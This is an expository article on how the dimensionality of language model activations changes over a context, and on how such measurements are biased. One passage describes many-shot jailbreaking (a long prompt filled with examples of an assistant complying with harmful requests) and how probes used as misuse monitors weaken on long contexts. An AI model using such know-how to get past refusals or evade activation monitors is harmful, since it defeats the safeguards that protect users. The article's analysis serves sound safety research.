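# How the dimensionality of language model activations changes over a context, and what it means for safety

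## What it means for a model's activations to have a dimension

For each word or word fragment in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises it many times before predicting what comes next. The dimension of a set of activations is roughly the number of independent ways in which they differ. Activations that differ in only a few ways lie near a line or a thin sheet inside the much larger space of lists the model could produce, while those that differ in many ways spread through more of it.

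Some researchers propose that this dimension grows as a model reads further into a text, and that the growth underlies how models learn from examples in a prompt, helps explain an attack that relies on very long prompts, and causes fixed-size safety tools to fail. But the measurements conflict, largely because they describe different sets of activations.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

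A language model reads tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The most common kind of model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. A token's context is everything the model has read up to and including that token.

If each word in "The ferry leaves at noon" is one token, the model starts by looking up a stored vector for each of the five tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind (*Gemma 2*, 2024), the lookup table has 256,128 entries and each vector has 2,304 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "noon" is the same in every text.

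The five vectors then go through a stack of layers, 26 of them in Gemma-2-2B. A layer adds its results to the vector already there instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth, it is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. A token's activation at a given layer is the state of its residual stream there. (One can also take measurements elsewhere, for instance on the output of a single component before the model adds it in, and these need not give the same answer.)

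Each layer makes two additions, one from a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately, and one from attention, which moves information between tokens. An attention head gives a weight to the current token and each earlier one, transforms their activations with a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that heads can't draw on later tokens. "Noon" can therefore take in information from "ferry", but not the reverse. A few layers up, the activation of "noon" in the ferry sentence will differ from its activation in "The trial resumes at noon".

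Context could affect dimension because later tokens have more text before them. The fifth and five-thousandth tokens of a document each get a vector of 2,304 numbers, but the later vector may carry information from five thousand tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory or bandwidth, and believe that part of the stream often holds information about tokens other than the current one. A natural guess is that later activations use more of the available space, though "use more space" could mean several things.

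### Three senses of dimension

A single activation is one point, and a point has no dimension worth measuring. Dimension belongs to a set of points, a cloud.

The *ambient dimension* is the length of the activation vector, which is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter model that Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The architecture makes this length the same at every position, so it cannot grow with context.

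The *effective dimension* of a cloud of activations is the number of directions in which it spreads, adjusted for how evenly it spreads across them. If a cloud varies equally along ten perpendicular directions and not at all along the rest, its effective dimension is ten. If nearly all of its variance lies along one of those ten, its effective dimension is only a little above one. The participation ratio is a common formula for effective dimension.

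The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the shape that the cloud forms. It is one for a curve and two for a surface, however much they bend. Researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbouring points.

A winding curve can have a much higher effective dimension than intrinsic dimension. Suppose a curve runs left, then up, then forward, and so on through dozens of perpendicular directions. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number, the distance along the curve, specifies any position on it. Its effective dimension is high, because its points spread over dozens of directions. Neuroscientists encountered this case before language model researchers did. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021), a review of recordings from animal brains, describes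 cells that track which way a mouse's head is pointing. Their activity forms a ring, so a single angle describes it, but the ring twists through many more dimensions than the two a flat ring would occupy.

Language models contain such curves too. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. To do this the model has to keep track of how many characters the current line already contains. The team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the 150 averages lie along a twisting curve. There is one underlying quantity, the count, but it takes six perpendicular directions to capture 95% of the variance. The curve also does real work: when the researchers altered activations within those six directions alone, the model changed its mind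 about where the line should end. They suggest a reason for the winding as well. A straight line would not keep the different counts distinct enough, and a separate direction for each count would take up far too much space. (These are averages. Individual activations also hold everything else the model has registered about the text, so a cloud of them would spread much more widely.)

Points scattered evenly over a flat square sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of 2, because it takes two coordinates to place a point on the sheet, and an effective dimension of 2, because the points spread equally in two directions. If the sheet is bent into the shape of a Pringle, the example in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020), it occupies three directions, but its intrinsic dimension is still 2. If the sheet is instead cut into a long flat ribbon, the intrinsic dimension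 is also still 2, but almost all the variance lies along the ribbon's length, so the effective dimension drops towards 1. Neither number limits the other, and a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in the other. If a longer context made a curve wind through more directions, its effective dimension would rise and its intrinsic dimension would stay the same.

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of real activations are far below the ambient dimension. In *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models*, Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023) ran large collections of texts through three OPT models with ambient dimensions of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. Using one activation per text at each layer, they estimated intrinsic dimensions on the order of ten. The exact figures may be too low, since estimators of this kind tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high.

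"Intrinsic dimension" is also the name of an unrelated quantity. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) asked how many numbers one has to adjust to fine-tune a model (train it further on a particular task). They froze the original weights, trained *d* new numbers, and used a fixed random projection to spread those numbers over all the weights as a correction. They defined the intrinsic dimension as the smallest *d* that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, but about 200 numbers were enough for the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. This quantity depends on the model's weights and the task, not on its activations, so it cannot rise as the model reads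 more text.

### Which activations go into the cloud

With images, the choice of cloud is easy because each image gives one vector per layer, and the cloud is the whole collection of these vectors at a given layer. A text gives one vector per token at each layer, so Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, begin their treatment of language models by asking which notion of dimension one is trying to estimate. Three clouds matter here, and at any fixed layer, say the twelfth, the ferry sentence can supply a point to each.

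The *cloud within a text* is the set of activations at successive positions in one text. For the ferry sentence, it contains the five vectors at "The", "ferry", "leaves", "at" and "noon". A real measurement would use a document of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

The *cloud across texts* takes one activation from each of many texts, always at the same position. At position five, it includes the ferry sentence's vector at "noon", the vector at "cello" from "My sister plays the cello", the vector at "horses" from "Nobody had fed the horses", and so on through thousands of texts. To look for growth in dimension, one compares the cloud at position five with the cloud at position five hundred. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measures dimension this way.

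The *cloud across prompts* contains one activation from each of many prompts for the same task. Suppose the task is to name the topic of a sentence, and one prompt reads "The ferry leaves at noon: travel. My sister plays the cello: music. Nobody had fed the horses:". The model should continue with something like "farming". This prompt contributes only its activation at the last token, the final colon. The other points come from other prompts that also have two worked examples. Growth here means that the cloud from prompts with ten examples has a higher dimension than the cloud from prompts with two. Last-token activations are a common choice because the model makes its prediction from that position. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) keeps only these, treating them as responsible for answering the question in a prompt.

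| Cloud | Where the points come from | What a longer context changes |
|---|---|---|
| Within a text | Successive tokens of one text | How much of the text the cloud covers |
| Across texts | One token from each text, at the same position | The position at which one takes the activations |
| Across prompts | The last token of each prompt for one task | The number of worked examples in each prompt |

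"Dimension grows with context" has no definite meaning until we specify which of these three clouds we mean, because their dimensions can be very different. If each text moved its activations along a straight line, and each line pointed in a different direction, the cloud within each text would have dimension one, while the cloud across texts could have hundreds. If instead all texts followed the same winding path at the same pace, their activations would coincide at every position. The cloud across texts would then be a single point, while the cloud within each text would extend in many directions. Real models fit neither case, but the definitions don't require the clouds' dimensions to change together.

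The number of points also limits a cloud's dimension. Five vectors span at most five directions, so the cloud within a text can gain dimensions simply because it gains points as the text goes on. The cloud across texts doesn't have this problem if we use the same number of texts at every position.

The choice of points affects the results. Schulte and Rügamer compared activations from different prompts and found them about as similar in direction in a Llama model's later layers as in its earlier ones. A previous study had found that similarity in Llama rose from layer to layer, but it used tokens from the same prompt, which share context and influence one another, so the two results are compatible.

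Even among clouds of the same type, the measured dimension can depend on which activations are sampled. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared 10,000 activations at nouns with 10,000 at prepositions in the model Qwen3-8B. The nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension at almost every layer. However, the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43, so the nouns' richer meanings may not explain the difference. When the researchers redrew both samples with 25 words each and 400 occurrences per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension. A comparison between early and late positions can be misleading for the same reason if the two clouds differ in anything besides the length of the context.

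Intrinsic dimension also depends on the layer, so any reported value should include the layer where it was measured. In five models, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2025) found a distinct phase of high intrinsic dimension in the middle layers (*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*).

### In-context learning, probes and sparse autoencoders

*In-context learning* is when a model gets better at a task by using examples or other information in the prompt, with no change to its weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) traces the idea to the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3. Each worked example is called a "shot". GPT-3's context window held only 2,048 tokens, which left room for few shots. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) describes how context windows of up to 128,000 tokens made it possible to include hundreds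 or thousands.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each entry of an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, which measures how far the activation extends in one direction. Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now uses them in Gemini to detect misuse. A probe can also score every token as the model writes, so a system can intervene partway through a harmful answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe built for this.

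A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Many SAEs have a sparsity budget, written K. The TopK design uses K directions for every activation, while BatchTopK shares a budget across a batch, so some activations get more directions than others. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a direction can help predict or steer behaviour without being part of the model's own computation.

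A change in dimension could cause a safety problem by making these tools less reliable. A simple probe measures activations along directions fixed during training, and a TopK SAE uses the same K for every token, however long the context. If activations came to occupy many more directions as a context lengthened, a probe trained on short texts might be affected by variation it had never learned to ignore, and an SAE's K features might be too few to describe the whole activation. Attackers can also exploit long contexts through many-shot jailbreaking, which weakens a model's refusals by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. If in-context learning involved a growth in dimension, the same growth might accompany the attack. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short contexts generalise poorly to long ones, but they also point to a simpler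 cause that needs no change in dimension. When a harmful passage makes up a small part of a long prompt, averaging over all the tokens dilutes its signal, and a probe design that used the highest-scoring token instead did better.

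## Measuring dimension by how variance is spread

Effective dimension depends on how a cloud's variance divides among perpendicular directions. To measure this, researchers subtract the cloud's mean from each activation and compute the covariance matrix of the result. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, as many as there are numbers in an activation, and each eigenvalue (written λ) is the variance along one of them. The full list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, has 2,304 entries for Gemma-2-2B. The number of entries above zero is the rank, but even a trace of noise along a new direction raises it by one. The measures below give weak directions less weight.

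### The participation ratio and the effective rank

The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If a cloud has variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 along four directions and none along the rest, its eigenvalues add up to 8 and their squares add up to 22. The participation ratio is therefore 8²/22, or about 2.9. If the four directions each had a variance of 2, the ratio would be 8²/16 = 4. If one direction had all the variance, the ratio would be 8²/8² = 1.

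The entropy-based effective rank starts from proportions. Divide each eigenvalue by the total to get its share *p*, compute the entropy −Σ *p* log *p*, and exponentiate the result. The shares here are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, and the effective rank is 2 to the power 1.75, or about 3.4. (Some researchers take shares of the singular values instead, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. That version gives 3.8 for the same cloud.)

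The two measures can differ a lot when the spectrum has a long tail of small eigenvalues, because entropy is more sensitive to the tail, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out. Suppose the cloud also has a variance of 0.02 along each of 100 more directions, which together hold a fifth of the new total variance. The participation ratio rises from 2.9 to 4.5, and the effective rank rises from 3.4 to 10.9.

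In practice, measures can differ by much more than this. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) gives several figures for the internal states of one small model. The stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, is about 40. The participation ratio is 398. Capturing 90% of the variance takes 1,131 directions, and capturing 99% takes 2,099. Two papers could therefore correctly report dimensions of 40 and 2,099 for the same states, so comparing dimensions means little unless they were computed with the same measure. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) used effective rank to compare the residual streams of different models on contexts of 32,000 tokens. It was generally higher in the middle layers of models with fewer, wider attention heads.

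### The U-statistic

Lubana and colleagues first tried better-known estimators of intrinsic dimension to measure the cloud across texts at each position, but these either required too much computation or saturated. Their own measure, the U-statistic, uses only the angles between activations.

Take M activations from M different texts at the same position, and rescale each to length 1. The Gram matrix G contains the dot product of every pair, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. Write ‖G‖² for the sum of the squares of all M² entries. M of these entries pair an activation with itself and equal 1. Subtracting them leaves the squared cosines for the M² − M pairs of different activations, so their average is (‖G‖² − M) / (M² − M). The U-statistic is one over this average:

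U = (M² − M) / (‖G‖² − M)

To see why this is a dimension, let C be the average of the matrix *xx*ᵀ over all activations *x* in the cloud. C is the second-moment matrix, which is the covariance matrix without the mean subtracted. For two activations *x* and *y* drawn independently, the squared dot product (*x*·*y*)² equals tr(*xx*ᵀ*yy*ᵀ), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Its average over *x* and *y* is tr(C²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues of C. The eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of an activation, which is 1. The participation ratio of C is therefore 1/tr(C²), which the U-statistic estimates. If the activations pointed in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, the average squared cosine would be 1/100 and the U-statistic would be about 100.

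Lubana and colleagues call this intrinsic dimension because they assume that each activation is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular directions from a fixed dictionary. If *k* of the directions carry equal energy (average squared weight) and the rest carry none, the U-statistic is about *k*. By the previous section's definitions, though, it is an effective dimension, since it doesn't use the distances between neighbouring points.

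### Leaving the mean in

The eigenvalues of C measure average squared distance from the origin, while those of the covariance matrix measure average squared distance from the cloud's mean. The two differ greatly when the cloud is far from the origin, because much of its energy then lies along the direction of its mean.

Suppose a share *m* of the energy lies on one direction that every activation has in common, and the rest spreads evenly over 100 others. Then tr(C²) = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²/100, which gives:

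| Share of energy on the common direction | Uncentred measure | Participation ratio after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

The activations vary along the same 100 directions in every row. Without centring, the measure cannot exceed 1/*m*², so at *m* = 0.9 it would still be about 1.2 even with 10,000 varying directions.

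Values of *m* this high do occur. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that the mean of last-token activations for 169 demographic groups was 0.95 times as long as a typical activation. Squaring that puts about 90% of the energy on one common direction, which caps the uncentred measure at roughly 1.2. With the common direction removed, the top three directions held 31%, 20% and 12% of the remaining variance, structure that the uncentred measure obscures. Closely related prompts like these are an extreme case. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) covers a broader sample, averaging activations for each token in the vocabulary. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the distance from these averages to their common centre was only 0.6 to 0.7 times the centre's distance from the origin, which corresponds to an *m* of around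 0.7. Individual activations vary more than averages do, so their *m* should be lower.

This makes a U-statistic that rises with position hard to interpret. If the common direction held half the energy early in a text and a tenth later, the U-statistic would rise from 4 to 55 with no change in the number of directions along which activations vary. Lubana and colleagues subtract a mean elsewhere in the paper, when they test how well earlier activations predict the current one, but their procedure for computing the U-statistic does not include this step. Subtracting the mean separately at each position would remove the ambiguity. The trend might survive, since *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, which centres its data, checked some of its comparisons without centring and found that they held, with smaller absolute values.

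### Too few samples

M points can spread in at most M directions, or M − 1 after subtracting their mean. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) computed the participation ratio of seven successive activations within a text, so none of their values could exceed 6. Their values for short and long contexts can still be compared with each other, since both come from seven points, but they aren't comparable to a participation ratio computed from thousands of texts.

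The bias begins well before the hard limit. Imagine pure noise with variance 1 in each of D dimensions, and compute the uncentred participation ratio from M samples in the obvious way. The sum of squared eigenvalues is the average, over all M² pairs of samples, of the squared dot product. For two different samples this is about D. For a sample paired with itself it is about D², and these pairs make up one in M of the total. The sum is therefore about D + D²/M, while the eigenvalues add up to D, so

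PR ≈ D² / (D + D²/M) = MD / (M + D)

With 500 samples in 2,304 dimensions, the result is about 411, less than a fifth of the true value. Even 10,000 samples give only about 1,870.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general rule. If the true dimension is γ, and we observe P samples and Q randomly selected neurons, then 1/PR is on average about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ. We can record every coordinate in a language model, so the number of samples is the main concern. The bias also shrinks differences, so with 500 samples, clouds whose true dimensions are 50 and 500 come out at about 45 and 250. The bias is worse when activations vary in length. If a tenth of the samples hold nearly all the energy, 500 samples limit the result about as much as 50 would.

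When the activations all come from one text, the sample-size bias alone can look like growth in dimension. If the true dimension were 300 throughout, the same rule would give a participation ratio of about 75 after 100 tokens and 231 after 1,000. These figures only illustrate the direction of the error, because the rule assumes independent samples and successive tokens are far from independent. To show growth within a text, researchers have to compare equal numbers of tokens or correct for the bias.

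The excess comes from pairing samples with themselves, so Chun and colleagues average only over combinations of different samples. For vectors of length 1, with no centring, their correction reduces to exactly the U-statistic. Lubana and colleagues' measure therefore avoids the sample-size ceiling, though it still has the problem with the mean. Centring complicates the algebra because the mean comes from the same samples, and the corrected formula needs at least four of them. A small bias remains because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't give an unbiased ratio.

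Chun and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known dimension of 50, on four sets of brain recordings, and on a Llama 3 model. For the Llama model, they took the final-token activation of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low at every layer, though it still broadly rose towards the middle layers and fell after them. The corrected version also showed finer differences between layers that the bias had flattened.

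### Very large values and the choice of normalisation

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes "massive activations" in language models as a few extreme, nearly constant entries at fixed places in the activation vector, mostly on the first token or on delimiters. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) recorded a largest entry of 17,536 in the small model Pythia-410M, on the first token at layer 8. In a version of the model with a modified attention mechanism, the largest entry was 378.

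One such token can determine the measured dimension of a whole text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proved that the top direction of the uncentred cloud must hold at least as much energy as the first token's activation. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others. The first activation then holds 99.9% of the energy, and the participation ratio is about 1.002 regardless of the other 999 activations. Subtracting the mean barely helps, because the first token remains an outlier.

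Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found this in six real models. The entropy of the spectrum collapsed at the layers where the length of the first token's activation increased sharply. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they then deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The activation stayed close to normal size, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. So when someone reports that a model "compresses" a text in its middle layers, the result may depend on whether they included the first token.

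The cloud across texts has a similar problem. If every text begins with the same start-of-text marker, the activations at that position are identical, because no earlier tokens can influence them, and the U-statistic there is exactly 1. Starting the texts with different words may not help much. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, after a particular layer, the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input. A graph of dimension against position that starts at the first token will therefore begin with a rise that has little to do with how much context the model has processed.

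At later positions, some texts will happen to have a delimiter. Suppose 5% of the activations are 100 times as long as the others and all point the same way, while the rest spread evenly over 100 directions. The uncentred participation ratio is about 1.0. After rescaling every activation to length 1, as the U-statistic requires, it is about 87. Rescaling discards the lengths, but some evidence suggests that direction matters more. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found across 18 models that behaviour depended on the direction of activations, not their length.

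Rescaling whole activations does not fix a coordinate that is large in all of them. Centring removes the coordinate if it is constant, but if it varies, it can dominate even a centred measure. For example, if 100 independent coordinates have equal variance and one is multiplied by 10, the participation ratio drops from 100 to 3.9. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation would bring the ratio back to 100, but would also inflate coordinates that hold little except noise. No choice of scaling is neutral, because every normalisation of this sort stretches the cloud of activations along some axes, and the participation ratio is unchanged by rotation but not by such stretching.

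### What a high value means

If two clouds have the same number of samples and have been centred and normalised in the same way, a higher participation ratio for one means only that its variance is spread more evenly over directions.

The U-statistic describes the whole cloud of activations, not any single activation. Imagine 1,000 perpendicular directions, with each activation lying along just one of them and all 1,000 equally common. The U-statistic is about 1,000, even though a single direction describes each activation completely. If instead every activation were the same mixture of all 1,000 directions, the U-statistic would be 1. Lubana and colleagues treat their measure as approximating the number of concepts needed to explain the data, which may be reasonable for the whole collection of texts at a given position. But each activation at that position doesn't necessarily contain that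 many concepts, because the texts might simply have grown more different from one another.

Variance also doesn't measure what a model uses. In Guda's models, the direction that determines the predicted next token was nearly perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance. Guda also intervened on the thousands of low-variance directions, which add almost nothing to a participation ratio, and found them necessary at every step of text generation.

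## Measuring dimension by distances between neighbouring points

A spectrum describes a cloud of points as a whole, so it counts every direction that a winding curve passes through. Estimators of intrinsic dimension instead use small neighbourhoods, where a smooth curve looks like a straight line and a smooth surface looks like a plane. Doubling the radius of a neighbourhood multiplies the number of points in it by about two on a line, four on a plane, and 2^d in *d* dimensions.

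### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which estimates dimension using only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. The ratio of these distances is μ = r₂/r₁.

Suppose the points near a given point lie evenly scattered in *d* dimensions. If the second neighbour is at distance r₂, the first must be somewhere inside the ball of radius r₂, and every place in that ball is equally likely. The ratio exceeds some number *m* exactly when the first neighbour falls inside the smaller ball of radius r₂/*m*. Dividing the radius by *m* divides the volume by m^d, so the probability of this is m^(−d). The probability that the ratio is at most μ is therefore

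F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

In two dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest in a quarter of cases. In ten dimensions, this happens in about one case in a thousand. We don't need to know the density of the points, because it doesn't appear in the formula.

To get an estimate, take logarithms. The probability that ln μ exceeds *t* is e^(−dt), which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. We can therefore average ln μ over all N points and take the reciprocal:

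d ≈ N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. The logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077, which add up to 0.423, so the estimate is 5/0.423, or about 11.8. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, note that replacing N with N − 1 removes an upward bias. Here that lowers the estimate to 9.5. Their formulas also imply a standard error of more than half the true dimension with five points, but only about 1% of it with 10,000. With samples of realistic size, chance therefore matters much less than whether the assumptions hold.

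The method mainly assumes that density is roughly constant from each point out to its second neighbour. Density can still vary widely across the cloud if it changes gradually. A few extreme ratios can badly distort the average, so Facco and colleagues fit a line to the distribution of ratios after discarding the largest tenth. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 after trimming. For an evenly filled 14-dimensional cube, trimming made little difference (14.09 against 13.91).

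### Estimators that look farther

Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator, which is older than TwoNN, uses the *k* nearest neighbours of each point. It divides the distance to the *k*-th neighbour by the distance to each closer one, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal. With *k* = 2 there is only one ratio, and the formula is the same as TwoNN's.

GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues developed, skips a point's closest neighbours and compares the distances to two farther ones. The second typically has twice the rank of the first, such as the 128th nearest and the 64th. A ball that holds twice as many points has about twice the volume, so in *d* dimensions the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller should be near 2^(1/*d*), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. The estimated dimension is the *d* that makes the observed ratios most likely. Repeating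 this with farther neighbours shows how the estimate changes with scale.

The correlation dimension uses the distances between all pairs of points. *Estimating fractal dimensions* (Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues, 2021) explains that the share of pairs closer than some distance ε should grow as ε^d. The dimension d is the slope of the straight part of a graph of the logarithm of this share against the logarithm of ε. If the points come from successive moments of one process, the count should leave out pairs that are close in time, since these are close in space whatever the shape of the cloud. The same precaution makes sense for successive tokens of a text. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) applies the method to a model's output rather than its residual stream, treating the list of next-token log-probabilities at each position as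 a point. It finds values near 6.5 for encyclopedia articles.

### Too few points

Measuring a correlation dimension requires pairs of points that are close together, and these are rare in high dimensions. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, worked out how this limits the estimate. Suppose we only trust the slope at distances below a tenth of the cloud's diameter. N points form about N²/2 pairs, and in *d* dimensions roughly one pair in 10^d is that close. Once 10^d exceeds N², we should expect no such pairs, so the estimate can't go much above 2 log₁₀ N. This limit is 6 for 1,000 points, 8 for 10,000 and 10 for 100,000.

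The choice of a tenth is a convention. If we accept distances up to half the diameter, the limit for 10,000 points rises to about 27, but half the diameter is too large to count as a small neighbourhood. Datseris and colleagues checked the limit on a simulated chaotic system with a dimension of about 6.9. With 500 points, for which the limit is 5.4, they got between 5.6 and 5.9. Other researchers want far more data. *The prediction of future from the past* (2012) cites a rule from Smith that a dimension of D takes about 42^D points, which is over five billion for six dimensions. It also says that many researchers in the 1980s overlooked the problem of short records, and that misleading papers appeared even in important journals, including some that claimed the whole climate had a dimension of about 3.

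By the 2 log₁₀ N rule, measuring a dimension of 6.5, the value Du and Tanaka-Ishii report, requires at least 1,800 tokens, which a long article can contain. They also report values above ten for randomly shuffled texts. Measuring those requires more than 100,000 tokens, so for any shorter text the estimates must depend on larger distances between points.

TwoNN isn't subject to this exact limit. It gave 14 for the cube with 2,500 points, where the rule would allow only 6.8, because it assumes the density is even instead of measuring how counts grow with distance. But this assumption becomes less plausible in high dimensions. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a ball, the point nearest the centre is typically about 1% of the way to the edge in two dimensions, 40% in ten, and 91% in a hundred. At 91%, the neighbourhood is practically the whole cloud, including its edges and bends. When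 Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator on shapes of known dimension, both estimates were too low, and the shortfall grew drastically as the true dimension rose.

We can correct for this if we know what kind of distribution the points come from. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) draws samples of the same size as the real data from normal distributions of known dimension, records the typical ratios of neighbour distances, and uses them to calibrate the estimate. How well this works for activations depends on how much they resemble a normal distribution at the scale of their nearest neighbours.

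### Noise and the choice of neighbourhood

Noise raises the estimate. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space and added a little random noise to each coordinate. A single number specifies a point's position along the spiral, so the intrinsic dimension is 1, but TwoNN gave 2.99. The nearest neighbours were so close that the noise determined the distances between them.

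More data can make this worse, because it brings the neighbours closer. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to points on a flat plane. The estimate was correctly 2 with around 1,000 points, but rose as they added more. They recommend running TwoNN on random subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range over which the estimate stays constant. For 1,032 images of handwritten 2s, they found a plateau at 13.4 with subsamples of 300 to 500 images, and a higher estimate with the full set.

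It's hard to say which variation in activations is noise. The low-variance directions that Guda found necessary for text generation would look like noise on this kind of graph. A plateau shows that the estimate is stable over a range of distances, but the model may still use variation at shorter distances.

The number of neighbours can matter even without added noise. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to several well-known collections of images:

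| Neighbours used | ImageNet | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 38 | 17 | 18 |
| 10 | 43 | 24 | 22 |
| 20 | 43 | 26 | 23 |

The ImageNet estimate rises from 26 with three neighbours to 43 with twenty. Pope and colleagues note that the estimator's upward bias grows with the number of neighbours. They also say that the ranking of the collections doesn't depend on this number. That is nearly right, but CelebA ranks below CIFAR-100 with three or five neighbours and above it with ten or twenty.

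For language models, Osman and colleagues predicted when such a reversal should happen. They took 10,000 activations at nouns and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. Activations of the same word tend to cluster together. If each noun occurs more often than the number of neighbours GRIDE uses, the neighbours are mostly the same noun in other contexts, and the estimate describes how context changes that one word. If each noun occurs less often, the neighbourhood must include other nouns, and the estimate describes how the nouns are arranged relative to one another. The switch should begin when the number of neighbours equals the number of occurrences per noun, and it did at all six scales they tried. Samples with fewer different nouns had the higher dimension below the switch and the lower dimension above it.

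This explains why, in their comparison, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions until both samples contained the same number of different words. GRIDE used 128 neighbours, and each noun occurred about four times on average, while each preposition occurred about 230 times. The estimator was therefore mostly measuring distances between different nouns, but between occurrences of the same preposition.

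The mix of tokens in a cloud also matters when comparing the clouds that researchers use. If every prompt for a task ends in a colon, the cloud across prompts contains a single token in many contexts, while a cloud across ordinary texts contains thousands of different tokens. Even with the same number of points and the same estimator, the two intrinsic dimensions describe different things.

### Duplicates

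If two activations are identical, r₁ is zero and TwoNN's ratio is infinite. This happens easily in language models, since two texts that begin with the same words have identical activations until the wording diverges. In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) therefore remove duplicates first. They then apply TwoNN separately to small neighbourhoods of token activations and average the results. Their estimates stabilised as they used more text.

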